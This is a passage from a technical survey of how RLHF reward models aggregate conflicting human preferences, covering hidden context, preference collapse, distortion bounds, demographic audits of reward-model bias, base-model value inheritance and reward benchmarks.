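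Ratings could in principle preserve the missing information. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a model fitted by least squares to people's actual values for each response converges to the average value. However, annotators would have to report those values on a common scale, and a person who uses the ends of a slider doesn't necessarily care more than one who stays near the middle. Siththaranjan and colleagues also warn that giving extra weight to intense preferences could make a model cater to the people with the most extreme views.

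### Hidden context and average win rates

In the Pell Grant case, a customer's income affects the label, but the reward model never receives it. Siththaranjan and colleagues call any such influence "hidden context". It includes the annotator's identity and goal, facts the annotator knew that were missing from the model's input, and passing errors of judgement.

Their experiment used data whose hidden context they knew. In Anthropic's public preference data, some comparisons record which response was more helpful and others which was less harmful. The researchers trained one reward model on each kind and a third on both, without labels to distinguish them. They then tested the models on jailbreak prompts, which are written to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer. For each prompt, they checked whether the harmful response scored higher than a safe one.

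| Training comparisons | Harmful response scores higher | Correct on helpfulness test |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Harmlessness only | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Both, pooled | 25.1% | 68.2% |

The pooled model kept most of the accuracy on helpfulness but scored the harmful response higher about seven times as often as the harmlessness model did. The researchers did not train a policy on these scores. The hidden context here was the instruction that annotators followed rather than a conflict between people, but fitting a reward model treats both the same way.

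Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that when pooled comparisons cover more than two responses, the fitted rewards rank the responses by average win rate, which is the average rate at which a response beats each of the others. The Borda count, a voting rule, produces the same ranking. The proof assumes unlimited data, a separate score for every response, and equal sampling of all pairs.

Let p(a, b) be the share of people who choose response a over response b. At the best fit, the slope of the total loss with respect to each score is zero. For response a, this means

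sum over all b ≠ a of [ σ(r_a − r_b) − p(a, b) ] = 0

In other words, the fitted scores predict the same total number of wins for a as it actually has. Suppose that r_a is higher than r_b. Against any third response c, the scores predict more wins for a than for b, because σ(r_a − r_c) is greater than σ(r_b − r_c). When a and b are compared with each other, the scores predict that a wins more than half the time. The predicted total is higher for a, and since predicted and actual totals are equal, a's actual win rate is higher too. By the same reasoning, equal scores mean equal win rates, so ranking responses by score always gives the same order as ranking them by win rate.

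If a response never loses a comparison, no finite score fits the data best. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore add a small penalty on large scores, which leaves the ranking of responses unchanged.

### When the majority's favourite comes second

The response with the highest average win rate can differ from the one that wins every majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. A majority prefers A to each of the others, but B has the higher average win rate, 70% compared with 60% for A, because everyone prefers B to C.

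| Response | Wins against A | Wins against B | Wins against C | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 0.6 | 1.24 |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 0.7 | 1.55 |
| C | 40% | 0% | – | 0.2 | 0 |

A beats each rival by 60 to 40, yet B has the highest reward. The last column comes from solving the optimality condition for these win rates, with C's score set to zero. Three scores can't reproduce all three win rates, and the best fit reverses the most important comparison, predicting that 58% of people prefer B to A when only 40% do.

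If the developer drops C from the data, A leads B by log(0.6/0.4) = 0.41, even though nobody's preference between A and B has changed. The order of A and B therefore depended on C, a response that nobody ranks first.

B may still be the better choice, because everyone ranks it first or second, while 40% rank A last. Whether that outweighs the majority's preference for A depends on how strongly people feel. Suppose the 60% value A, B and C at 10, 9 and 0, and the 40% value them at 0, 10 and 9. Then B has the higher average, 9.4 against 6. If the values are instead 10, 1 and 0 for the 60% and 0, 2 and 1 for the 40%, A averages 6 and B averages 1.4. The reward model still ranks B above A in this second case, even though every majority vote between two options gives the same order as their average values. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist.

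They also identify conditions under which the reward order does match the average values. The two match if people's values scatter around each response's average in the same way (for example, in bell curves of equal width) and independently from one response to the next. The match can fail when one response divides people and the others don't, as with the information about Pell Grants.

The result also depends on which pairs annotators compare. If the developer never asks anyone to compare B with C, the fit gives A a lead of 0.41 over both. Annotators could exploit this dependence by misreporting their preference between B and C. If the 60% claimed to prefer C to B, B's average win rate would fall from 0.7 to 0.4, and their favourite, A, would come first. They would need to know roughly how others will vote, which a contractor working alone probably wouldn't.

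In many datasets, each prompt has only two responses, so a response's average win rate is its share of the vote. The three-response example applies more directly to data like InstructGPT's, which has four to nine responses per prompt. A real reward model also gives similar text similar scores, so comparisons on other prompts can shift the scores for a pair. The proof doesn't cover this effect because it lets every response have its own score.

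### How policy training amplifies a split

As the earlier example with a small β showed, policy training can turn a modest gap in reward into near certainty. In the exact solution for the policy, the odds of producing A rather than B are the starting odds multiplied by exp(g/β). Substituting the gap from the pooled fit gives

final odds = starting odds × (p / (1 − p))^(1/β)

With equal starting odds, the policy reproduces the vote at β = 1 and exaggerates it when β is smaller.

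| Annotators who prefer A | Reward gap | A's share at β = 1 | A's share at β = 0.1 | A's share at β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51% | 0.04 | 51% | 60% | 88% |
| 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 88% | over 99.99% |
| 70% | 0.85 | 70% | 99.98% | over 99.99% |

Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case in which the policy virtually ignores a minority preference. They first consider a policy that maximises reward with no penalty for moving away from the starting model. This policy always gives the highest-scoring response, even if people preferred it by only 51 to 49.

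They also show that a penalty doesn't make the policy match the vote, because it carries over the starting model's tendencies. Suppose 70% of annotators prefer A, but the starting model produces B nine times as often as A. Even at β = 1, the final odds of A are (1/9) × (7/3), or about 0.26, so the policy gives A only 21% of the time. If the starting model had favoured A by 9 to 1, the policy would give A 95% of the time. The reward model represents the vote perfectly in both cases, so more annotators or better labels would not remove this bias.

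Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for variety, −log π(y|x). The best policy then makes each response's probability proportional to exp(r), regardless of the starting model, so a reward gap of 0.85 between two responses splits their probabilities 70–30. Almost all strings of text are gibberish, and the variety reward would favor those too, so they apply it only to text that resembles natural language. Compared with ordinary RLHF, their method reduced the KL divergence between the policy and the reward model from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama-2-7B and from 1.16 to 0.68 for the smaller OPT-1.3B. Matching the reward model's scores more closely doesn't necessarily bring the policy closer to people's preferences.

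Matching the vote isn't always desirable, either. If 70% of users firmly want A and 30% firmly want B, a policy that always gives A satisfies 70% of them. A policy that gives A 70% of the time, without knowing who is asking, satisfies

0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58%

The minority does better under the second policy, since 30% of its members get what they want instead of none, but fewer people are satisfied overall. Variety is more clearly useful when the same user asks repeatedly, or when the model is meant to show the range of opinion on a question. When a question has a correct answer, reproducing the minority's errors would be a defect.

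### Why one reward cannot fit two groups

In *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024), Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues present an impossibility result for RLHF with a single reward. They argue that diversity in preferences leads to a mismatch in rewards, which in turn leads to a failure of alignment. Xiao and colleagues describe the central step as a lower bound on the reward mismatch, meaning that when groups differ, a single reward function must misrepresent some of them by at least a certain amount.

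A case with two responses shows the logic. Assume that two groups choose A with probabilities p₁ and p₂, that they make up shares w and 1 − w of the data, and that the reward model sees the prompt and response but not the group. Any reward gap predicts a single probability q for everyone. The two errors satisfy

|q − p₁| + |q − p₂| ≥ |p₁ − p₂|

so no choice of q is right for both groups unless they agree. The pooled fit chooses q = w·p₁ + (1 − w)·p₂, which makes the error (1 − w)·|p₁ − p₂| for the first group and w·|p₁ − p₂| for the second. If 80% of annotators belong to a group that prefers A 70% of the time, and the rest prefer A only 20% of the time, q is 60%. The prediction is off by 10 points for the larger group and 40 points for the smaller one.

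A good fit to the pooled votes can hide these errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) describes two groups of equal size, one that chooses an option 80% of the time and one that chooses it 20% of the time. A model that swaps the two groups' preferences still matches the overall 50–50 split. A single reward can't swap them because it makes the same prediction for both groups, but if it predicts 50%, it matches the overall split while being wrong by 30 percentage points about each group.

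None of this shows how large the mismatch is in practice. In the surveys discussed earlier, the average differences between demographic groups were often around five or six percentage points. If two groups differ by five points on a pair, a single reward can predict their preferences with errors that add up to five points. Individuals, or groups defined by what they want, may differ much more. A mismatch also doesn't always change the policy's choice. If one group prefers A 90% of the time and the other 60%, a single reward fitted to both will get both rates wrong but still favor A, the response each group usually prefers.

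The impossibility applies to a reward model that gets no information about the user. In principle, adding the user's group or history to the input removes that impossibility. A policy that must give everyone the same response will still disappoint some people, even when the developer knows exactly what each group wants.

### How much average satisfaction can fall

Serving every group is a demanding goal. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask whether RLHF achieves something more modest, a high average across users. They measure the shortfall with a ratio from the theory of voting:

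distortion = best achievable average utility / average utility of the trained policy

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means users get half of what they could have had. A method's distortion is its worst case over all possible populations.

Gölz and colleagues assume that every user assigns each response a utility between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a personal Bradley-Terry model. If a user's utilities for two responses differ by d, the user chooses the one with higher utility with probability σ(s·d), where s measures how closely choices follow utility. (They write β for s, but it is unrelated to the β in the policy objective.) They consider one prompt at a time and assume unlimited comparisons.

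If each user supplies one comparison, they prove that no method can guarantee a distortion below

D = (s/2) · (1 + exp(−s)) / (1 − exp(−s))

Suppose a user would pick the best possible response over the worst one 99% of the time. Then s = log(99/1), or about 4.6, and D is about 2.34.

The proof uses a population in which every vote is tied. For example, suppose 19% of people value response A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the other 81% value A at 0 and everything else at 0.1. The minority almost always picks A. The majority prefers the other responses only slightly, so its members still pick A 39% of the time, and A gets half of the votes overall. A's average utility is 0.19 and every other response's is 0.08, a ratio of about 2.3. This difference can't be detected from the comparisons, so any method that relies on them can do no better than guessing.

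If each user makes several comparisons, a method could in principle find A by tracking which choices came from the same person. The bound still holds for methods, including RLHF, that give little probability to a response that loses every head-to-head vote.

How RLHF does relative to this minimum depends on what else Gölz and colleagues assume:

| Setting | Worst-case distortion of RLHF |
|---|---|
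| Policy can move as far as it likes; responses in each pair drawn independently | at most D², and at least about s when s is large |
| Policy must stay near the starting model | can grow exponentially with s |
| Policy must stay near the starting model; responses in each pair not drawn independently | no upper limit |

For s = 4.6, D² is about 5.5, so in the first setting RLHF always achieves at least 18% of the best possible average. DPO has the same distortion as RLHF in this analysis. Nash learning from human feedback instead looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. Its distortion is at most D in all three settings.

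Exponential distortion arises when the reward model learns mostly from comparisons that don't matter to the final policy. Imagine three responses, A, B and C. A large majority loves C, finds A slightly useful and finds B useless. A tiny minority wants only B. Nearly all comparisons involving A or B are against C. A and B both usually lose, but the minority's votes can give B a slightly better record than A, and so a higher reward. This is harmless if the policy can produce C. But if the starting model almost never writes C and the policy has to stay close to that model, the choice is effectively between A and B, and RLHF picks B.

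The example works only if the responses that annotators compared differ greatly from those the starting model produces. Developers avoid this mismatch when they sample the responses to be compared from the starting model, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF can be in that case.

These are all worst-case results, so they don't estimate how much users of existing chatbots lose. They also measure only average utility, so a policy with a distortion of 1 could leave a minority with nothing if everyone else gained enough. The bounds also assume that utilities are comparable between people. In the tied example, A has the higher average only if the minority values A more than about 4.3 times as much as the majority values the other responses.

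### Measured gaps on diverging pairs

In theory, a reward model trained on every vote should assign a small reward gap to a pair of responses that divides people evenly. Zhang and colleagues tested this on MultiPref and HelpSteer2. For each dataset, they fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct into two reward models, one trained on merged labels and the other on each annotator's label as a separate example. For HelpSteer2 they also trained regression models, which predict the 1-to-5 helpfulness score directly. They measured the reward gaps on 500 held-out pairs from each dataset, and also ran two larger public reward models on the MultiPref pairs.

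In the table, an "agreed preference" is a pair on which no annotator rejected the majority's choice, and an "agreed tie" is one that most annotators called a tie. For the Bradley-Terry models and Skywork, the figures are the average predicted probability that the higher-scoring response wins. For the other models, they are the average difference in score. The last column gives the chance that a pair with the sharpest kind of conflict, where annotators significantly preferred opposite responses, has a smaller gap than a pair without such a conflict.

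| Reward model | Test data | Agreed preferences | Agreed ties | Sharp conflict has smaller gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | MultiPref | 0.79 | 0.66 | 46% |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | MultiPref | 0.67 | 0.58 | 44% |
| Bradley-Terry, merged labels | HelpSteer2 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 48% |
| Bradley-Terry, every label | HelpSteer2 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 49% |
| Regression, merged labels | HelpSteer2 | 1.57 | 0.86 | 49% |
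| Regression, every label | HelpSteer2 | 0.68 | 0.34 | 48% |
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B | MultiPref | 0.84 | 0.76 | – |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward | MultiPref | 7.33 | 3.48 | – |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that reward models leave about as large a gap between the rewards of the two responses in diverging pairs as in agreed ones, even when they train on every label. Training on every label shrank the gaps, as we would expect if majority labels exaggerate a preference, but it shrank them for agreed pairs as well as diverging ones. If the gap were a useful sign of disagreement, the last column would be well above 50%. With perhaps 50 to 75 sharp conflicts in each test set, the margin of error is around eight points, so none of the six figures is clearly different from chance.

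The result is less stark for the regression model with merged labels. Its average gap was 1.22 on all diverging pairs, about halfway between the 0.86 on agreed ties and the 1.57 on agreed preferences. On the sharpest conflicts it was 1.34. The percentages in the last column may also look worse than they should, because the comparison pairs seem to include agreed ties, which have small gaps for a different reason.

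One possible reason the gaps on diverging pairs are so large is how the researchers measured them. They took the gap in favour of whichever response the reward model preferred, so an error in either direction counts as decisiveness. Even if a model's gaps on evenly split pairs were pure noise around zero, their average size would be well above zero. This would also account for some of the gap on ties.

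Another explanation is that three to five votes don't reliably show how divided people are. Even if five in six people preferred response A on every pair, groups of four annotators would disagree on about half of the pairs. A perfect reward model would give all of these pairs the same reward gap, log 5 = 1.6, and the researchers would find no difference between diverging and agreed pairs. This explains the sharpest conflicts less well, since strong opposing preferences should be rare on pairs where most people prefer the same response.

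Those pairs may have large gaps because their responses differ in obvious ways. Length was the most common cause of disagreement that Zhang and colleagues found. If a reward model has learned that longer responses usually win, it will score a 356-word response much higher than a 53-word one, even though this kind of pair divides people. Two responses that annotators call a tie are probably more alike, which would keep their gap small.

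In the theory, each response can also have its own score, while a trained model has to predict scores for text it hasn't seen. If nothing in the text indicates whether people will be unanimous or split, the model's best prediction is the average for similar pairs. Keeping every label helps only if the model can identify contested pairs from their content. Zhang and colleagues got somewhat better results when they trained models to predict the spread of opinion as well as the average, so the text must contain some usable signs of disagreement.

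Whatever the cause, the measured gaps are large enough to matter in policy training. On pairs that most MultiPref annotators called a tie, the Bradley-Terry model trained on every label gave one response a 58% chance of winning on average. With equal starting odds and β = 0.1, the best policy for a gap of that size would give that response 96% of the time. Researchers could repeat the test on prompts with at least ten judges, such as those in Community Alignment, and compare the gap on each pair with the share of people who chose each response. This would help show how much of the gap comes from the reward model and how much from the small number of votes.

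## Whose preferences trained reward models match

Developers disclose little about their annotators, so researchers have to audit a finished reward model to learn whose preferences it fits best. They compare its scores with the opinions or choices of people whose backgrounds they know.

### Comparing scores with survey answers

Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on OpinionQA, a set of 493 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys of Americans. The surveys also record 12 traits, such as income and religion, which divide respondents into 60 groups. A reward model scored each answer option as if it were a chatbot's response, and a formula called the softmax turned these scores into shares that add up to one:

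share of option i = exp(r_i) / sum over all options j of exp(r_j)

With two options, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. Elle then compared the model's shares with those of each group:

alignment = average over questions of [1 − distance between the two sets of shares / largest possible distance]

An alignment of 1 means the shares are identical. For OpinionQA, Elle used the Wasserstein distance, which measures how many answers would have to move, and how far along the scale, to turn one distribution into the other. A shift from "very good" to "somewhat good" therefore counts for less than a shift to "very bad". The options in PRISM are chatbot replies with no natural order, so for PRISM Elle used the Jensen-Shannon distance, which ignores order.

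Across all PRISM participants, alignment ranged from 0.732 for the Beaver reward model to 0.930 for one from the OpenAssistant project. Alignment here measures how similar two distributions of answers are, not how often the answers agree. On a question with two options, a 50–50 split has an alignment of 0.930 with a 58–42 split and 0.732 with a split of about 80–20. Alignment varied more between reward models than between groups.

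The order of the groups was more consistent across reward models. Elle ranked the OpinionQA groups by how well they matched each model and compared the rankings using Spearman's correlation, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation between pairs of models was 0.67. People with incomes below $30,000, people with no education beyond high school, and Southerners were among the best matched. Hindus, Buddhists, atheists, and people with very liberal or very conservative views were among the worst matched. Elle concludes that reward models consistently favour some groups' opinions over others'.

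### Could the metric produce this ordering?

One model, UltraRM, lowers the average to 0.67. Its average correlation with the other six models was only 0.05, while those six ranked the groups almost identically, with an average correlation of about 0.92. Three of the six are OpenAssistant models, which may have learned from similar data, but the other three come from separate projects.

The six models matched both very liberal and very conservative people poorly, and they matched Democrats and Republicans worse than independents. If the models leaned towards one side, we would expect them to match that side well. A better explanation may be that they gave the options nearly equal scores. The softmax turns nearly equal scores into nearly equal shares, which are closest to the group whose answers are most evenly spread, regardless of how the models rank the options.

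The table shows this for three invented reward models and a question with four options, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The divided group gives each answer 25% of the time. The agreeing group gives them 70%, 20%, 5% and 5% of the time, in that order, and the disagreeing group has the same percentages in reverse.

| Scores for the four options | Alignment with divided group | With agreeing group | With disagreeing group |
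|---|---|---|---|
| Model A: 0.3, 0.1, −0.1, −0.3 | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Model B: −0.3, −0.1, 0.1, 0.3 | 0.92 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Model C: 3, 1, −1, −3 | 0.55 | 0.90 | 0.20 |

Models A and B put the options in opposite orders, but both match the divided group best. Over many questions, some with more agreement than others, both models would rank the groups in much the same way. Model C puts the options in the same order as A, but its scores are ten times as large and it matches the agreeing group best. A developer can offset larger scores in policy training by raising β, but the alignment metric has no such adjustment.

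Elle argues that relative rewards matter more than absolute ones because two reward models that rank responses identically will train the same policy. With a KL penalty, the size of the gaps between rewards matters too. The correlation of 0.67 also compares rankings of groups, and the example shows that two models can agree on how groups rank while ranking the responses in opposite orders.

Another of Elle's tests suggests that some of the models could barely distinguish between answers. In StereoSet, a dataset for measuring stereotypes, the model scores a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype, and one unrelated to the context. Beaver scored the unrelated sentence highest 34% of the time, about as often as a random choice would. UltraRM did so 19% of the time, the lowest rate of the seven models, and was also the only one with a different ordering of groups. Both results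 would make sense if UltraRM's scores varied more between options, but two results from seven models can't establish that.

Small samples may also lower some groups' rankings. If only a few Hindus or Buddhists answered a question, the shares choosing each answer would be uneven by chance, which tends to increase the distance from a smooth distribution. Researchers could test both explanations by measuring each group's distance from equal shares and by repeating the audit after rescaling every model's scores to the same spread.

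The correlations for single traits are harder to interpret because some of them involve very few groups. The survey records two sexes, so the correlation between any two models is 1 if both match the same sex better and −1 if they don't. The average of 0.43 for sex means that six models matched one sex better and the seventh matched the other. For US citizenship, the average of 0.05 means that the models split five to two. Seven coin tosses would split six to one or seven to zero an eighth of the time, so neither result is strong evidence. The ordering was also less consistent on PRISM, where the average correlation between models was about 0.43.

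Elle also tried to change the results by adding a description of the user to the prompt, such as "I was born as a female", or by telling the model to answer as a member of a group. Across the three prompt styles tested, the effects were very small (0.06 to 0.15 on a scale with a maximum of 1), and most models matched the target group better without the added text. But ordinary preference data doesn't include descriptions of the user, so these models had little opportunity to learn to use them. A reward model trained on data that includes them might respond differently.

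All seven models are from 2023, and the largest has 13 billion parameters. Elle ran them between March and November 2024, so the results may not apply to newer reward models, which use different base models and preference data.

### Counting agreement with people's choices

A more direct audit checks how often a reward model prefers the same response as a person did. Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Voices Are Rewarded Equally*, did this for nine reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, using the ratings in PRISM. They turned each participant's ratings of the replies to a message into pairs and calculated an agreement rate for each group:

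agreement(s) = pairs on which the model and the user prefer the same response / all pairs from users in group s

The agreement disparity is the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates:

agreement disparity = largest value of |agreement(s) − agreement(t)| for any two groups s and t

If a model agrees with Christians on 68% of pairs, with Muslims on 66% and with Hindus on 60%, the disparity is 8 percentage points. This measure depends only on which response in each pair the model scores higher, so it avoids the problem of scale in Elle's audit.

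| Attribute | Groups compared | People in smallest group | Disparity across the nine models (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 3 | 20 | 0.8–5.6 |
| Age | 6 | 95 | 1.0–5.4 |
| Employment | 7 | 43 | 1.3–5.3 |
| Education | 8 | 3 | 2.5–6.0 |
| Marital status | 4 | 21 | 2.0–7.3 |
| Location | 9 | 43 | 2.7–8.1 |
| Ethnicity | 7 | 8 | 3.5–8.4 |
| English proficiency | 5 | 5 | 4.2–11.1 |
| Religion | 10 | 3 | 7.8–16.1 |

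Li and colleagues conclude that reward models are generally unfair across groups, most by location, ethnicity and religion, and less by gender and education. They suggest that larger models tend to be fairer, but note that differences in training data could explain this. The largest model, with 27 billion parameters, had the smallest disparity by age (1.0) but the biggest by religion (16.1).

The religion figures depend heavily on small groups. PRISM has three Sikh participants, five Hindus and six followers of folk religions. The Sikhs contributed roughly 140 response pairs. If a reward model agrees with everyone 65% of the time, the standard error for a group of this size is about 4 points. The disparity is also the gap between the highest and lowest of ten agreement rates, so chance variation inflates it. Given the sizes of all ten groups, we would expect a disparity of about 7 points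 by religion even from a model that agrees equally well with everyone.

This calculation assumes that the pairs are independent, but four replies to one message produce six overlapping pairs, and each participant contributed many pairs. The disparity expected by chance must therefore be above 7 points. The lowest figures for religion may contain no real difference, though the highest are harder to attribute to chance. For age, the same calculation gives an expected disparity of only about 1.3 points, and seven of the nine models have more than twice that. So the smaller gaps by age are better evidence of a real difference than some of the larger gaps by religion.

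Running many tests is less of a problem. Li and colleagues compared nine attributes for nine models, and 58 of the 81 results were significant at the 5% level, when chance alone would produce about four. After a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of tests, 37 remained significant. But they used Pearson's chi-squared test, which treats every pair as independent, so the p-values are too low. Even with p-values that are too low, one model's 10.1-point disparity by religion was not significant (p = 0.22).

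Even a real gap between groups may not mean that a model represents one group's preferences better. Participants judged replies to their own messages, and Kirk and colleagues found that groups differed in which topics they raised. If one group asks more factual questions, where a reply may be plainly wrong, a reward model should more easily pick the response that the group prefers. A group that writes more about abortion or religion may get four careful replies of similar quality, which should make its preferred response harder to pick.

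Differences in consistency would have a similar effect. Suppose a model's ranking matches the real preferences of two groups on 80% of pairs. If people in one group give the opposite answer by mistake 10% of the time, the measured agreement is

0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 74%

If the error rate in the other group is 20%, agreement falls to

0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%

The disparity between the groups is six points, even though the reward model represents both equally well. Ruling this out would require both groups to judge the same pairs, and to judge some of them more than once.

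In a second test, Li and colleagues replaced the people with GPT-4o, which answered the same controversial questions, such as whether internet gambling should be legal, as an imagined member of each group. The average reward was −6.3 for answers written as a non-religious person and −7.2 for answers written as a Buddhist. GPT-4o may have written weaker or more stereotyped answers as the Buddhist, so the gap doesn't show that the reward model scores real Buddhists' views lower. The same uncertainty affects FaRM, a method that tries to fix such gaps by training a reward model to score these answers equally across groups.

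A check on official statements from seven countries has a related weakness. Statements from Italy received higher rewards than those from Australia, but they differed in content as well as origin.

Li and colleagues suggest that the gaps by location, ethnicity and religion arise because a few regions supply most of the annotators. Their audit can't test this, because the training data doesn't record annotators' backgrounds. Annotators may not be the only cause, since disparities differed between two of the nine models that came from the same developers and used the same preference dataset, Skywork. One started from a Llama language model and the other from Gemma. Their disparities were 2.3 and 7.3 points by marital status, and 1.1 and 4.6 points by gender. The two also differed in size and training method, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the starting model.

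### Values that come from the base model

Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model, called the base model, to output a score. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested whether the base model's values carry over to the reward model. They had ten leading reward models based on Llama (from Meta) or Gemma (from Google) score every word or word fragment in their vocabularies as a possible answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?"

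A further comparison used words that psychologists had classified under two broad values, agency and communion. Agency is about achieving individual goals and includes words such as "success" and "skills". Communion is about relationships and includes "love" and "friends". Across 27 positively worded prompts, Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than Gemma-based ones did, and Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. Both differences reversed when 27 other prompts asked for the worst thing, so the models were not simply giving some words high scores whatever the question.

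On average, both the Gemma-based and the Llama-based models had more communion words than agency words among their ten highest-scoring words, but the gap was larger for the Gemma-based models. The Gemma-based models averaged five communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based models averaged 3.7 communion words and 2.3 agency words.

Christian and colleagues found the same pattern in the language models themselves. They measured how likely the pretrained and instruction-trained versions of Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B were to produce each word. In both versions, Llama ranked agency words higher for positive prompts and Gemma ranked communion words higher. The difference must therefore have existed before these models were trained as reward models.

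They also used the link between policies and rewards that makes DPO possible. If one language model were the result of training another with a KL penalty, we could recover the reward from their probabilities. With Gemma as the starting model and Llama as the result, it would be

implied reward(x, y) = β · log [ π_Llama(y|x) / π_Gemma(y|x) ] + a constant for each prompt

This formula can give extreme values to word fragments that neither model would produce, so Christian and colleagues multiplied the difference in log probabilities by the average of the two models' probabilities for the word. On the "greatest thing" question, "Freedom" ranked first out of more than 85,000 words and fragments, and only a formatting symbol ranked below "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-trained Llama and Gemma models that they compared, with model sizes from 1 to 70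 billion parameters.

A controlled experiment gives better evidence than these comparisons that the bias passes into a reward model. The researchers trained reward models from Llama 3.2 3B and Gemma 2 2B with identical preference data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs from Skywork, the gap between the two models narrowed early in training, then levelled off about a third of the way through without closing. In other runs using 13,000 to 106,000 pairs from a second dataset, more data reduced the gap further, and roughly 100,000 pairs or more seemed necessary to mitigate it. The choice of dataset made little difference.

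More data didn't always remove the differences. In an additional experiment, reward models based on Qwen, a model family from Alibaba, still differed from the Llama and Gemma ones after training on 100,000 pairs. Two models from another team, one based on Llama and one on Gemma, also differed widely after more than 630,000 pairs. That team's method deliberately preserved the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its values.

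The bias might last partly because ordinary preference data contains little information about such questions. If annotators compare two explanations of a computer program, their labels don't show whether freedom is better than love, so the reward model has to extrapolate from what it learned in pretraining. Adding more data of the same kind might then help less than adding a few comparisons about values.

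The experiment mostly tested single-word answers, and Christian and colleagues cite only preliminary evidence that longer ones follow the same pattern. They also didn't compare the reward models with particular groups of people, so it's unclear whether a preference for agency words makes a model agree more often with, for example, younger users or Americans. But the results do show that we can't infer from an audit alone that a reward model's annotators came from the group it matches best. The match may instead come from the text its base model learned from.

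### Separating the annotators' influence

Testing the same language model before and after preference training separates the effects of that training from any bias the model already had. Ryan, Held and Yang did this in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation* (2024) and found that the training affected performance unevenly across countries. But such a difference could come from the annotators' choices, the prompts, the candidate responses, the developer's instructions or the reward model's own base model.

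*Rejected Dialects* (Mire et al., 2025) used synthetic text to test 17 reward models for bias against African American Language. If two responses differ only in dialect, a gap in their scores can't come from their subject. The gap could still arise because annotators rejected responses in the dialect, because the data contained too few of them, or because the base model had learned to associate the dialect with poor writing.

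Testing whether annotators' traits pass into a model requires varying the annotators. A small, informal experiment did this with PRISM participants from the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. It tested whether training a model on people's choices in everyday conversations would also move it closer to their country's public opinion on political and social issues. For each country, the experiment used DPO to train a separate copy of a language model with 0.5 billion parameters on about 600 preference pairs. All the pairs came from conversations in which participants could talk about anything, rather than those that asked them to discuss values or controversial topics.

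There was no reliable sign that the models matched their own country's survey answers more closely than those of the other three countries. Each model's similarity to its own country's answers, minus its average similarity to the other three countries' answers, was +0.022 for the United States, +0.021 for the United Kingdom, −0.016 for Mexico and −0.033 for Chile. All four confidence intervals included zero.

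The pattern of signs looks as if British and American traits transferred and the others didn't, but it would appear without any transfer. All four models had a similarity of about 0.74 to American and British opinion and roughly 0.71 to Chilean and Mexican opinion. With exactly these values for every model, the American and British scores would be

0.74 − (0.74 + 0.71 + 0.71)/3 = +0.02

and the Chilean and Mexican scores would be

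0.71 − (0.74 + 0.74 + 0.71)/3 = −0.02

A better comparison would test all four models against the same country's opinions. On Chilean opinions, the British-trained model did slightly better than the Chilean-trained one, by 0.002, the opposite of what we would expect from transfer.

The effect on style was also weak. The American-trained model used more colons and the British-trained one more question marks, but a classifier using 22 features of the writing identified which model had written a text only 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. With so few pairs and such a small model, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect. The participants also had different conversations, so even a clear difference between the models might have come from the prompts and replies rather than from the participants' preferences.

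To test whether a difference between reward models comes from their annotators, researchers could have two groups label the same preference pairs under the same instructions. They would then train one reward model on each group's labels, using the same base model and number of labels. Ali and colleagues came closest to this design when they trained models on separate groups' ratings, but those groups had largely judged different responses.

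Two further checks would make the result more convincing. The first, as in the experiment by Ali and colleagues, is to count a gap between groups as evidence only if it is larger than the gap between models trained on random halves of one group. The second is to repeat the experiment with several base models. If the groups differ in the same direction with Llama, Gemma and Qwen, the difference is unlikely to depend on one model's pretraining.

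Such an experiment would need many pairs, because groups often make the same choice. If two groups' majority choices differ on 5% of pairs, their reward models would be trained on different majority labels for only 50 of 1,000 shared pairs. Researchers could first collect a few labels per pair, use them to find subjects on which the groups seem to differ, and then gather new pairs on those subjects. They would also have to test the reward models on ordinary prompts, because a difference on those subjects would overstate how much the groups' preferences differ in general.

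## What benchmarks, AI judges and leaderboards show or hide

Developers usually start comparing reward models with a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts and responses for which its creators have already chosen the better response. A reward model's score is the share of prompts for which it picks the same response. This works well when the rejected response contains a mistake, but the benchmark counts only one choice as right even when people reasonably disagree.

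### Benchmarks with one correct answer

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) contains 2,985 prompts, each with a chosen and a rejected response. The researchers looked for pairs with a clear reason to prefer one response. Some chat pairs set a response from GPT-4 Turbo against one from Alpaca 7B, a much weaker model. In the coding pairs, one program works and the other has a bug. In some safety pairs, the chosen response is a refusal, while in others it answers a harmless question that contains an alarming word. The researchers argue that when one answer is better for factual or other clear reasons, a good reward model should choose it 100% of the time.

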